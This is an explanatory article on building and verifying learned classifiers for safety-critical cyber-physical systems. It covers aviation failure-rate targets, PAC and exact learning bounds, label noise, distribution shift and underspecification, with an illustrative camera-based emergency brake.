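# Trustworthy machine learning for safety-critical cyber-physical systems: approximate learning and exact verification

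## Safety-critical systems, learned classifiers and formal verification

A cyber-physical system is a physical machine or process that software controls. Sensors such as cameras and pressure gauges measure its state, a program computes a response, and actuators such as motors, valves and brakes carry it out. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) gives surgical robots, self-driving cars and the smart electricity grid as examples. An airliner's flight controls and an insulin pump are also cyber-physical systems.

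Engineers now put learned components into such systems, meaning parts whose behaviour comes from fitting them to data rather than from rules written by a programmer. These components are attractive mainly for perception, because nobody knows how to write rules for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image. But they fail fairly often, and in some of these systems a failure can kill people.

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report from the US National Academies, defines a system as safety-critical if its failure or malfunction can physically harm people, property or the environment. Anti-lock brakes, ventilators, radiation therapy machines, train control and reactor shutdown systems qualify.

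### How engineers set a tolerable failure rate

Safety engineers define risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. Because no machine is free of risk, they agree on a tolerable level with regulators and the public, and they call a system safe once its risk is below that level. The tolerable level varies considerably with the setting. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that the public tolerates hundreds of thousands of deaths a year in motor vehicles but only tens in commercial aircraft. The tolerable risk for the same aircraft can also differ between commercial and military service.

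The best-known safety target comes from civil aviation, where a failure condition that would destroy an airliner should occur, on average, no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Certification guidance derives this figure from historical accident rates. Serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from failures of the aircraft's own systems, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems combined. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred such failure conditions and divided the total equally, leaving 10⁻⁹ for each. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 33 years to fly a billion hours. The record suggests that the approach works. The fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, which the National Academies translate into one flight every day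 for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

Designers repeat this division inside each system. Where the failure of any one part can cause the harm, the parts' failure rates add up, so each part gets only a share of the total allowed rate. Where two parts back each other up, the combined failure rate can be much lower. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in a thousand, and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in a million. Independence is a strong assumption, though, and anything that impairs both sensors at once violates it.

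Many industries express the resulting targets as safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 for the least critical functions to SIL 4 for the most critical. In the National Academies' examples, traffic lights at an intersection could require SIL 1, while fly-by-wire flight controls, in which a computer converts the pilot's inputs into commands to the control surfaces, would need SIL 4. For a function in continuous use, the general standard IEC 61508 sets the permitted rate of dangerous failures at 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour for SIL 1 and 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour for SIL 4. Higher levels require more redundancy, more rigorous testing and tighter limits on design and operation.

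### Learned classifiers

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For a camera, the input is an image, which a computer represents as a list of perhaps millions of numbers. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

Training sets the parameters. People collect examples and pair each one with the right answer, its label: this image is "pedestrian", that one is "traffic sign". A loss function then assigns a number to each mistake, and an algorithm changes the parameters, little by little, to bring down the average loss over all the examples. In the notation of Varshney and Alemzadeh, where *h* is the classifier, *x* an input, *y* its label, *L* the loss and *m* the number of examples, the quantity to minimise is

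$$R^{emp}_m(h)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L(h(x_i),y_i)$$

The loss in this formula is usually an abstract distance between the classifier's answer and the label. It does not account for harm to people, so overlooking a child may count as much as mistaking a van for a lorry. The figure that matters in operation is the error rate, which is the probability that the classifier is wrong on a new input drawn from a stated distribution. A low average loss in training does not guarantee a low error rate, because the formula averages only over examples already collected.

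Training also changes what it means for a component to work. An engineer can check a conventional component against a written description of its function. The National Academies observe that, for a learned component, the set of training examples takes the place of that description.

### What formal verification proves

A specification states what a component or system must do, precisely enough that someone can check whether it does. An example is "Whenever the classifier outputs 'obstacle', the program commands full brake pressure within 50 milliseconds." "The brake should respond quickly" is too vague to be a specification. Formal verification proves that a mathematical model of the system meets its specification in every case covered, usually with a computer searching for the proof.

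Unlike testing, formal verification covers every case. Suppose a brake program reads two 32-bit numbers, one for speed and one for distance. These can take 2⁶⁴ combinations of values, and a rig running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all. A proof deals with whole groups of inputs at once, just as one line of algebra shows that x² + 1 is positive for every real number x. However, the proof applies only to the model of the system. If the model leaves out worn brake pads, the proof does not cover a car that has them.

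A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves a property or finds a counterexample, which is a specific case where the property fails.

A verifier can be sound without being complete. Suppose a verifier tracks only ranges and is given the function f(x) = x − x, for x between 0 and 1. Subtracting one number between 0 and 1 from another gives a result between −1 and 1, so the verifier can prove that f(x) is always below 2. It cannot prove that f(x) is always below 0.5, even though f(x) is always 0. Since no counterexample exists either, it has to return "unknown". This verifier is sound because its range always contains the true value, but it is incomplete because it cannot prove every true property. Engineers often accept incompleteness in exchange for speed. Unsoundness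 is much harder to accept in a safety argument, because a result of "proved" might be false.

### The gap between the two standards

ImageNet is a benchmark of photographs, each labelled with an object that appears in it. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat all earlier methods on it by a wide margin, and deep learning has since cut the error rate from 26% to under 3%. The National Academies call a 5% error rate on ImageNet excellent performance, but contrast it with current safety practice, which expects critical subsystems to fail less than once in 10⁹, a rate at least 50 million times lower. Their committee considers it essentially impossible to reach that rate through statistical learning alone. It concludes that engineers must design systems that meet the target even though their learned parts cannot, for instance by adding radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with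 laser light) for when the camera fails.

The comparison is rough because the 5% is a share of images, aviation's 10⁻⁹ is a rate per hour, and the committee gives its own 10⁻⁹ no unit. The error rate per image that a system can tolerate depends on how often a wrong answer would matter. The ImageNet figure is also generous, because error rates this low count an answer as correct when the right label is among the classifier's five best guesses, while a braking system must act on one. The learned component still falls short, since these differences are small beside a factor of 50 million, but the comparison does not directly give a requirement for a particular classifier.

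The committee described the field as of the end of 2024, and learned controllers for robots have improved quickly since. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported a 96% success rate for a humanoid robot running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model. The result came from a pilot on working production lines in Hungary and Germany, where the robot took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and laid them in trays in the order each vehicle needed (Infobae, *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz*, 2026). DeepMind's Kanishka Rao said that closing the remaining 4% would be difficult (UA.News, *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*).

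Success rates are lower when the controller is a general-purpose language model and the tasks are more varied. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested such models as controllers of a simulated humanoid in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task, then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

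*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) reports that on five robot benchmarks, the best controller completes 43% of tasks at least 80% of the time, up from 25% of tasks three months earlier. Playground counts a task as saturated at 80%, but a safety-critical system would need a far higher success rate.

A 4% failure rate at sorting parts is far less serious than a 4% rate of injury, because a misplaced bracket is only a nuisance. A success rate applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. The National Academies describe a racing drone with a learned controller that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions outflew it easily.

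### A camera-based emergency brake

An emergency brake shows how a tolerable failure rate becomes a requirement on a classifier. All the numbers in the example are illustrative. A car has a forward-facing camera, and a classifier assigns what the camera sees to one of two classes, "obstacle" or "clear". The output "obstacle" triggers the brake. The car meets an obstacle that calls for emergency braking once in ten hours of driving, and the tolerable rate of missed brakings is 10⁻⁷ per hour. If *p* is the probability that the classifier misses an obstacle it meets, then

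$$0.1 \text{ encounters per hour} \times p \le 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}, \quad\text{so}\quad p \le 10^{-6}$$

The classifier may miss at most one encounter in a million. A miss means that the output stays at "clear" until it is too late to brake, so one wrong image among many good ones need not be a miss. The calculation assigns the whole allowance to the classifier. A real design would reserve part of it for the camera, the computer and the hydraulics, which would make the classifier's limit stricter.

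A classifier that missed 5% of obstacles would leave the car unbraked once in 200 hours, which is 50,000 times the tolerable rate. A Stony Brook University project summary on CPS-VO (2023), a website for research on cyber-physical systems, says that a solution with superior performance 99.9% of the time may still be unacceptable in such a system. If the classifier missed one obstacle in a thousand, the car would fail to brake once in 10,000 hours. A million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, would then fail to brake 30,000 times a year, where the tolerable rate would allow 30.

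The classifier has to meet the limit of one miss in a million while also keeping false alarms rare. A classifier that output "obstacle" for every image would never miss an obstacle, but the car would never move. At 30 images a second, with a brake that reacted to each image separately, a false-alarm rate of 5% per image would produce 5,400 false alarms an hour, and hard braking on an open road endangers whoever is driving behind.

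### Three separate questions

Checking whether the classifier is right about the world requires comparing its outputs with what was actually on the road. The result is a probability that holds for stated conditions. Varshney and Alemzadeh distinguish risk, where the probabilities of the possible outcomes are known, from epistemic uncertainty, where they are unknown or only partly known. An engineer who has measured the brake's miss rate on dry roads in daylight can calculate the risk for those conditions, but faces mostly epistemic uncertainty on the first night of snow.

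A verifier can try to prove that a trained network satisfies a written property, because the network is a fixed mathematical function. For example, a change invisible to the human eye led AlexNet to label a photograph of a school bus an ostrich, so an engineer might ask for a proof that no change below a certain size alters the output for a given image. Such a proof would be exact, but it would not show that the output is correct. An obstacle detector that output "clear" for every image would pass the check and miss every obstacle. The engineer also needs the network to output "obstacle" whenever there is an obstacle. Nobody can write that property in terms of pixel values, which is much of the reason for training a network.

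The safety of the whole system also depends on the car's speed, its stopping distance, the other sensors and the driver. A slow shuttle whose radar detects most of what the camera misses might be safe with a mediocre classifier. Even with a flawless classifier, a car that needs 40 metres to stop is unsafe if the obstacle first comes into view 20 metres away.

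## Why learning from examples gives only approximately correct classifiers

In the emergency brake example, the classifier must miss no more than one obstacle in a million. Whether training can produce such a classifier depends on how many examples are needed to learn a function. Computational learning theory has studied this question since the 1980s. Broadly, a moderate number of random examples is enough to make errors uncommon, but making them very rare takes far more, and eliminating them can require examples of nearly every possible input.

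### Probably approximately correct learning

A learning algorithm, or learner, chooses one function from a set of candidates. Each candidate is called a hypothesis, and the set is the hypothesis class, *H*. For a neural network, each setting of the parameters gives one hypothesis. The learner usually chooses the hypothesis with the lowest average loss on the training examples, a method known as empirical risk minimisation. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the share of training examples that the hypothesis gets wrong.

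In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined what it would mean for a learner to succeed. In Valiant's model, an unknown function *f*, the target, assigns the right label to every input. The learner receives *m* inputs with their labels, each drawn independently from an unknown training distribution *D*, and outputs a hypothesis *h*. In this notation, the error rate of *h* on new inputs from *D* is

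$$\text{error}(h)=\Pr_{x\sim D}[h(x)\neq f(x)]$$

A learner is "probably approximately correct", or PAC, if with probability at least 1 − δ it outputs a hypothesis whose error rate is at most ε. This must hold for every distribution, for every target in a class fixed in advance, and for any ε and δ between 0 and 1. Valiant also wanted the learner to finish in a reasonable time.

The number ε is the highest error rate allowed after successful training. Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that a learner might have to see every possible input to rule out very rare cases. The number δ is the highest allowed probability that training fails because the sample was unlucky. A random sample of street scenes might contain no cyclists, for example, and no learner could make up for that. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, at most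 one training run in a thousand, each with a fresh sample, would produce a classifier that is wrong more than 1% of the time. Neither number identifies which inputs the classifier gets wrong.

### How many examples are enough

Suppose that *H* is finite and contains the target, and that the learner always finds a hypothesis that gets every training example right. Call a hypothesis bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad hypothesis gets one random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, so it gets all *m* right with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |*H*| bad hypotheses, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Therefore

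$$\Pr[\text{some bad hypothesis fits all } m \text{ examples}]\le |H|\,e^{-\varepsilon m}$$

If no bad hypothesis fits the examples, the one that the learner picks must be good. Requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ and solving for *m* gives

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Learning a simple rule takes few examples. If each object on the road is described by 20 yes-or-no attributes, a rule such as "in our lane, and moving, and not flat" can require, forbid or ignore each attribute. There are therefore 3²⁰ possible rules, about 3.5 billion, and ln|*H*| is about 22. With ε and δ both at 0.01, fewer than 2,700 examples are enough to find, with at least 99% probability, a rule that is at least 99% accurate.

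A neural network has a much larger hypothesis class. With a million weights (a network's main parameters) of 8 bits each, it has 2^8,000,000 possible settings, so ln|*H*| is about 5.5 million. Reaching an error rate of 1% then requires about 5.5 × 10⁸ examples, and reaching 10⁻⁶ requires about 5.5 × 10¹². The emergency brake's limit applies to encounters with obstacles, so each example would have to be one encounter. At one encounter every ten hours, a million cars driven 300 hours a year would take about 185,000 years to collect 5.5 × 10¹² examples.

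The number of examples required depends mostly on ε. Lowering δ from one in a hundred to one in a billion adds only about 1,600 examples to the 550 million needed for a 1% error rate, whereas dividing ε by ten multiplies the total by ten. A better proof could not remove the dependence on ε altogether, because if a group of inputs has a total probability far below 1/*m*, a sample of *m* examples will probably contain none of them, and the learner can only extrapolate from other inputs.

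If no hypothesis fits the training data perfectly, learning takes even more examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the gap between the training error and the true error for a finite class as roughly the square root of ln|*H*|/*m*, so halving the gap takes four times as many examples. With the standard constants, keeping the gap below 1% for the million-weight network takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁰ examples, and keeping it below 10⁻⁶ takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁸.

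The formula also leaves out the computation needed to find a hypothesis that fits the examples. A brute-force search would find one in any finite class that contains the target, but searching 2^8,000,000 candidates would take unrealistically long. Servedio points out that finding a fitting hypothesis is often computationally hard even when the number of examples is modest.

### Tighter bounds for real networks

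Real networks do far better than this calculation suggests. ResNet-18 is a widely used image classifier with 11.7 million parameters. After training on the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, it misclassifies about 5% of new images. At 8 bits per parameter, though, ln|*H*| is about 65 million, and dividing by 50,000 gives an upper bound of about 1,300 on the error rate. Learning theorists call this bound vacuous because an error rate can never exceed 1, so the bound is true but rules nothing out.

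The bound is loose partly because it adds up the failure probabilities of all settings of the weights, even though many settings compute the same function and training reaches only a tiny fraction of the settings. The bound also covers every possible distribution and target, including photographs with random labels, while real photographs and their labels are much more regular.

For infinite classes, theorists replace ln|*H*| with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is *n* + 1 for rules that compare a weighted sum of *n* numbers with a threshold. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, worst-case VC bounds for neural networks grow at least in proportion to the number of parameters and are often vacuous when a network has more parameters than it has examples. Bounds based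 on the size of the weights can be even worse. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) computed one of 3.8 × 10²¹ per cent for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in *Bound to Disagree*.

A better approach uses the fact that ln|*H*| is, up to a constant factor, the number of bits needed to specify one hypothesis. If someone can compress a trained network to far fewer bits without losing much accuracy, the bound can use the smaller number. Another family of methods, PAC-Bayes, adds random noise to the weights. If the network still works, its exact weights matter less, and the bound improves. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier PAC-Bayes results for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. The bound on the error rate fell from about 17% in 2017 to about 2.3% in 2021. But those bounds apply only to the noisy network, just as compression bounds apply only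 to the compressed one.

Bazinet and colleagues bound the error of the original network *f* by way of a simpler stand-in *h* whose error is easier to bound. Since *f* can be wrong only where *h* is wrong or where the two disagree,

$$\text{error}(f)\ \le\ \text{error}(h)+\Pr[f(x)\neq h(x)]$$

Estimating the disagreement takes only unlabelled images, which are easy to collect. They got their tightest results by training a stand-in on a random part of the training data and using the rest to bound its error.

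Göring and colleagues build their stand-in from the network's last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which it computes its answer. To label a new image, they find the training images with the most similar lists and take a majority vote. Their bound is the sum of three terms, each with a statistical margin: how often the vote is wrong, how often it disagrees with the network, and how often the network disagrees with a version trained on four fifths of the data.

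| Benchmark | Bound by | Error rate on test images | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Bazinet and colleagues | 0.50% | 1.79% |
| MNIST (digits) | Göring and colleagues | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Bazinet and colleagues | 5.84% | 17.36% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Göring and colleagues | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Göring and colleagues | 19.4% | 44.6% |

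Bazinet and colleagues' bounds hold with 99% confidence and Göring and colleagues' with 95%. All of these bounds are between two and about four times the measured error, a large improvement on 1,300 times. Göring and colleagues did better still with DINOv2, an image network that other researchers had trained on different pictures. A vote based on its last layer had an error rate of 0.9% on CIFAR-10 and a bound of 1.4%.

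Even 1.4% is 14,000 times the illustrative limit for the emergency brake. Better proofs would not bring the bound near that limit, because the networks themselves misclassify at least 0.5% of images. Both methods also rely on data held back from training, and the amount of that data limits how low the bound can go. Göring and colleagues warn against relying too much on their guarantee, which covers classification error under stated assumptions but does not certify that a system is safe to deploy.

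### Exact learning with queries

Exact learning requires *h*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every input, with no error tolerance ε. In the late 1980s the computer scientist Dana Angluin studied learners that meet this standard by asking questions. In a membership query, the learner presents one input and receives its correct label. In an equivalence query, it presents a whole hypothesis and receives either confirmation that the hypothesis matches the target everywhere or a counterexample, an input on which the two differ. As *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) notes, finitely many membership answers are generally not enough to identify the target.

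Suppose a machine has 1,000 on-off switches, and a hidden rule involving only three of them determines whether it starts. There are 2^1000 settings. The learner tries the setting with every switch off and guesses that all settings give the same result. An equivalence query returns a setting that gives a different one. The learner then tries a setting halfway between the two and keeps it along with whichever of the two gives the opposite result. After about ten such steps, the remaining pair differs in a single switch, so that switch must matter. The learner revises its guess to account for the switch and makes another equivalence query. It can learn the rule exactly with at most four equivalence queries and about 45 membership queries.

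Servedio reports no general method that uses random examples alone and is faster than trying every set of three switches, of which there are about 166 million. The equivalence queries also make the result certain. Without the last query, the learner could not rule out that a fourth switch matters in some setting it never tried.

People can answer membership queries about pedestrians by labelling images. To answer an equivalence query, someone would have to compare the classifier with the true concept over all possible images. A colour image with a million pixels and three 8-bit values per pixel has 2^24,000,000 possible forms, too many to check one by one. A proof could in principle cover them all, but it would need a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixel values, and no such definition exists. People may also disagree about borderline cases, such as a reflection in a shop window or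 a life-size figure on a poster.

The usual substitute for an equivalence oracle is to test the hypothesis on random labelled examples. Servedio gives the number of examples needed as proportional to ln(1/δ)/ε. Any mistake serves as a counterexample. If the hypothesis makes no mistakes, the learner can conclude with confidence 1 − δ that its error rate is at most ε, which is the PAC guarantee. Engineers who use Angluin's methods to learn models of software and network devices do something similar. *Active Learning of Symbolic NetKAT Automata* (2025), which is about learning how a computer network forwards packets, calls a true equivalence oracle a strong assumption and describes approximating one with many membership queries.

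Users of a deployed product can supply counterexamples too. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) models systems that developers release, monitor and revise when users report bad answers. In this model, users may accept a hypothesis before it is exactly right, so a lack of complaints does not prove it correct.

Counterexamples can also carry very little information. Suppose the target labels exactly one of *n* inputs positive, and each guess must also label exactly one input positive. An adversary can answer each wrong guess with the input that the learner labeled positive. Each answer eliminates only one possibility, so the learner may need *n* − 1 guesses. A counterexample for an emergency brake may be a collision, rather than a bad reply that someone flags, as it is for a chatbot.

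### Two rules that differ only on ties

*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) proves how many random examples exact learning needs. In one of the paper's examples, two rules read the left and right halves of a string of bits as whole numbers, so 40 bits give two 20-bit numbers. One rule outputs 1 if the left number is greater than the right, and the other outputs 1 if it is greater than or equal to the right.

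The two rules differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens for 2²⁰ (1,048,576) of the 2⁴⁰ possible inputs. If the target is "greater than or equal" and the learner outputs "greater than", the learned rule is wrong on all of these inputs. Its error rate on uniformly random inputs is still only 2⁻²⁰, just under 10⁻⁶, which meets the illustrative limit for the brake.

In general, if two hypotheses differ on a random input with probability *p*, any learner given fewer than 1/(2*p*) random examples has at least a 1/4 chance of failing to identify the target for at least one choice of target from the two. If none of the *n* examples falls where the hypotheses differ, the training data are the same whichever one is the target, so the learner gives the same output in both cases and is wrong in at least one. This happens with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − *np* and therefore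 more than 1/2 when *n* is below 1/(2*p*). The learner's failure probabilities for the two targets therefore add up to more than 1/2, so at least one of them exceeds 1/4.

For the 40-bit rules, the minimum of 1/(2*p*) is 2¹⁹, or about 524,000 examples. To have a 99% chance of seeing even one tie, a learner needs about 4.8 million. These numbers are large even though the rules are simple and every input is equally likely in training. Both rules compare a weighted sum of the bits with a threshold, and both output 1 about half the time. A more extreme pair is "always output 0" and "output 1 only if all the bits are 0". These rules differ on a single input, so for 40 bits the theorem requires at least 2³⁹ examples, about 550 billion.

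A learner could get around the theorem by always choosing the rule "greater than or equal", which is right whenever that rule is the target. György and colleagues also prove a theorem for learners with certain symmetries. An ordinary fully connected network trained by the usual small adjustments treats all input positions alike, and with a suitable starting point it also treats both labels alike. Swapping the two numbers and reversing the labels turns "greater than or equal" into "greater than", so the network must have the same chance of failure on both rules. With fewer than 2¹⁹ random examples, that chance is at least 1/4.

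Choosing the examples makes the problem much easier. A single membership query about a tie distinguishes the two rules. György and colleagues also prove that, for any such weighted-sum rule on *d* bits, one standard learner recovers the rule exactly from some set of at most 2*d* + 2 examples (82 for 40 bits). But choosing that set requires already knowing the rule.

An engineer who wants a network to compare two numbers knows the rule, and so can put ties into the training data and check the finished network against the rule on all 2⁴⁰ inputs, which takes about 18 minutes at a billion inputs a second. None of this is possible for pedestrian detection, where the engineer has no such rule. György and colleagues recommend exact learning for reasoning tasks, where rules determine the right answer, and accept that correctness on every new input cannot be achieved in general for tasks such as image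 recognition, which are defined only by data.

How much the ties matter depends on how often they occur. If the numbers came from two sensors measuring the same distance, ties might be common, and an error rate measured on random numbers would be useless.

### Errors that more data cannot remove

The results so far assume that each input has one right label and that the training labels are correct. Agnostic learning is a more realistic model in which inputs and labels come from a joint distribution, so the same image can appear once labelled "obstacle" and once labelled "clear". As Servedio explains, an agnostic learner aims for an error rate of at most OPT + ε, where OPT is the lowest error rate of any hypothesis in the class. More examples can reduce ε but not OPT.

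Part of OPT may be due to the network being too small to represent a better classifier, and a larger network can reduce that part. The rest comes from inputs that do not determine the class, and it affects every classifier that receives the same inputs. The best possible answer for an input *x* is its more probable label, which is wrong whenever the less probable one is true. The lowest achievable error rate is therefore the average of this smaller probability over all inputs:

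$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\min\{\Pr(\text{obstacle}\mid x),\ \Pr(\text{clear}\mid x)\}\big]$$

If a pedestrian and a shadow at long range in fog can both appear as the same grey patch a few pixels wide, and 70% of such patches are pedestrians, then a classifier that answers "obstacle" is wrong on 30% of them and one that answers "clear" is wrong on 70%. If one image in 10,000 is like this, no amount of training can bring the overall error rate below 3 × 10⁻⁵. (These numbers are illustrative.)

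A designer can still choose which errors to accept. Always answering "obstacle" for these patches would avoid missing anyone, but the car would brake for shadows. To reduce both kinds of error, the classifier needs more information, perhaps from a lidar or from the next few images as the car gets closer. This new input has its own minimum error rate.

The effect of wrong labels depends on how they arise. If each label is flipped at random with the same probability, below one half, the right label is still the more likely one for every input, and a learner with enough examples can find a nearly correct classifier. In 1988 Angluin and Philip Laird gave an efficient method for rules like the 20-attribute one above. It works at any noise rate below one half but needs more examples as the rate approaches one half. Random noise in the test data is a separate problem, because if 1% of the test labels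 are wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to be wrong 1% of the time. Engineers then cannot confirm an error rate of 10⁻⁶ without finding and correcting those labels.

Systematic mistakes are worse. If the people labelling images consistently overlook wheelchair users, any network that fits their labels perfectly will overlook them too. Learning theorists study the worst case, in which an adversary replaces a fraction of the examples with whatever will do the most damage. Servedio cites a result by Michael Kearns and Ming Li that, for nearly all hypothesis classes, no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε once this fraction exceeds 2ε/(1 + 2ε), however many examples it has. For an error rate of 10⁻⁶, the limit is about two bad examples in a million. Even without an adversary, a classifier can be wrong almost every time on one kind of scene if the labellers' mistakes are concentrated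 there.

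## How a classifier depends on its training data

A PAC guarantee limits the error rate only on new inputs drawn from the training distribution. A machine in the physical world rarely receives inputs from exactly that distribution. Fog becomes more common in winter, a mechanic replaces a camera, or manufacturers launch new vehicles after engineers have collected the training images. This difference between training and operation is called distribution shift. The National Academies consider it inevitable in real applications and observe that the usual learning algorithms and their theory break down when it happens.

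### When the mix of conditions changes

The error rate can rise even if the classifier performs exactly as before in each kind of weather. Suppose that a classifier is wrong on 0.1% of inputs on clear days and 5% in fog, and that a share *q* of driving takes place in fog. (These numbers are illustrative.) The overall error rate is

$$(1-q)\times 0.1\%+q\times 5\%$$

The overall rate is about 0.15% when 1% of driving is in fog and 0.59%, four times as high, when 10% is. An engineer could not have predicted this increase from the overall rate alone, but could calculate the rate for any mix of the two conditions after measuring each separately. On a day with fog all day, the rate is 5%, regardless of the annual average.

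Very low error rates are especially sensitive to the mix of obstacles. The emergency brake's illustrative limit is one missed obstacle in a million. A classifier that misses every overturned trailer and nothing else just meets this limit if overturned trailers make up one obstacle in a million. If they become ten times as common, its error rate rises to ten times the limit.

### A bound on the error after a shift

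Often nobody has labelled data from the new conditions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for this case. Let *S* be the training distribution and *T* the distribution in operation. For every hypothesis *h* in the class *H*,

$$\text{error}_T(h)\ \le\ \text{error}_S(h)+\tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T)+\lambda$$

The distance *d* is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of hypotheses in *H*, between how often the two disagree in training and how often they disagree in operation. The joint error λ is the smallest sum of error rates in training and in operation that any single hypothesis can achieve.

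The proof uses the hypothesis *h*\* that achieves this smallest total. In operation, *h* is wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree in operation at most ½*d* more often than in training. In training, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound.

Labelled test data from the training distribution give an estimate of error_S. An engineer can estimate the distance from unlabelled images alone, by training a second classifier to tell images from the two distributions apart. The better it does, the greater the distance. Finding the best classifier for this is usually computationally intractable, so failing to tell the images apart does not prove that the distance is small. The joint error cannot be measured without labels from operation, so Ben-David and colleagues have to assume that some hypothesis does well on both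 distributions.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose two hypotheses disagree on every foggy image and on no others. When fog rises from 1% to 10% of driving, they disagree 9 percentage points more often. Even if λ is zero, the bound is then about 9.1%, while the true error rate is 0.59%. If the weather changes from entirely clear to entirely foggy, the same pair makes ½*d* equal to 1, and the bound is vacuous.

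The joint error is large when the same image needs different labels in the two settings. For example, a white lump on the road might nearly always be a plastic bag in summer and a block of ice in winter. If the bag and the ice look identical to the camera, no classifier can be right in both seasons, and no number of unlabelled images would reveal the problem.

Attempts to shrink the distance can increase the joint error. One popular method trains a network to convert clear and foggy images into internal representations with the same statistical distribution. Suppose that 10% of the clear scenes contain an obstacle but 40% of the foggy ones do. Any classifier that uses these representations must output "obstacle" equally often in both conditions, so its error rates on clear and foggy scenes add up to at least 30%.

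### Weather and gaps in the training data

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them in bad weather and at night. They measured performance with mAP50, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true one sufficiently.

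| Condition | Loss of mAP50 relative to clear days |
|---|---|
| Fog | 0–3% |
| Snow | 16–24% |
| Rain | 19–35% |
| Night | 50–63% |

The detector with the best clear-weather score found 55% of the labelled people in clear daytime images and 36% at night. The losses at night were 22–34% for cars and 77–88% for buses, although the night images contained only 57 buses. Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses entirely to the conditions, but their clear and bad-weather images come from two different datasets, so the streets and cameras probably differed too.

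Despite the small loss above, fog can severely impair detection. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) reports that a detector found only 7.6% of objects in very heavy simulated fog, and 23.2% after training on fog of that density. "Works in fog" is therefore too vague for an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. The low figure after training also suggests that the images had lost much of the information needed to detect objects, and more training data cannot remove the resulting errors.

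Where there are no training examples, the classifier's answer depends on what Varshney and Alemzadeh call its inductive bias, the way that type of model tends to extend patterns. Gu and Easwaran (2019), in *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS*, describe a classifier that had to decide from two distance readings whether a small wall-following robot was turning sharply right. It was almost 100% accurate on its training samples but only 66% accurate on test samples from elsewhere in the range of readings, where it was still highly confident.

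If a classifier takes only two readings as input, an engineer can plot the training samples and see the gaps. Images are much harder to check because, as the National Academies point out, every image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel. Detecting unfamiliar inputs during operation is a separate task that has its own errors.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Even a large training set can leave a network's behaviour undetermined. For example, in the standard epidemic model, infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and when β = 0.45 and *D* = 4. One cannot tell the two epidemics apart from early case counts, yet at the peak about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first and 12% in the second.

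D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, used this example to introduce a problem they found throughout machine learning. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. To look for this in image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training images.

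The copies were nearly equally accurate on ordinary test images, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. More natural changes also increased disagreement between copies. Two copies typically gave different answers for about a quarter of ordinary photographs, but for half of the photographs in a set that showed the same kinds of object in unusual settings.

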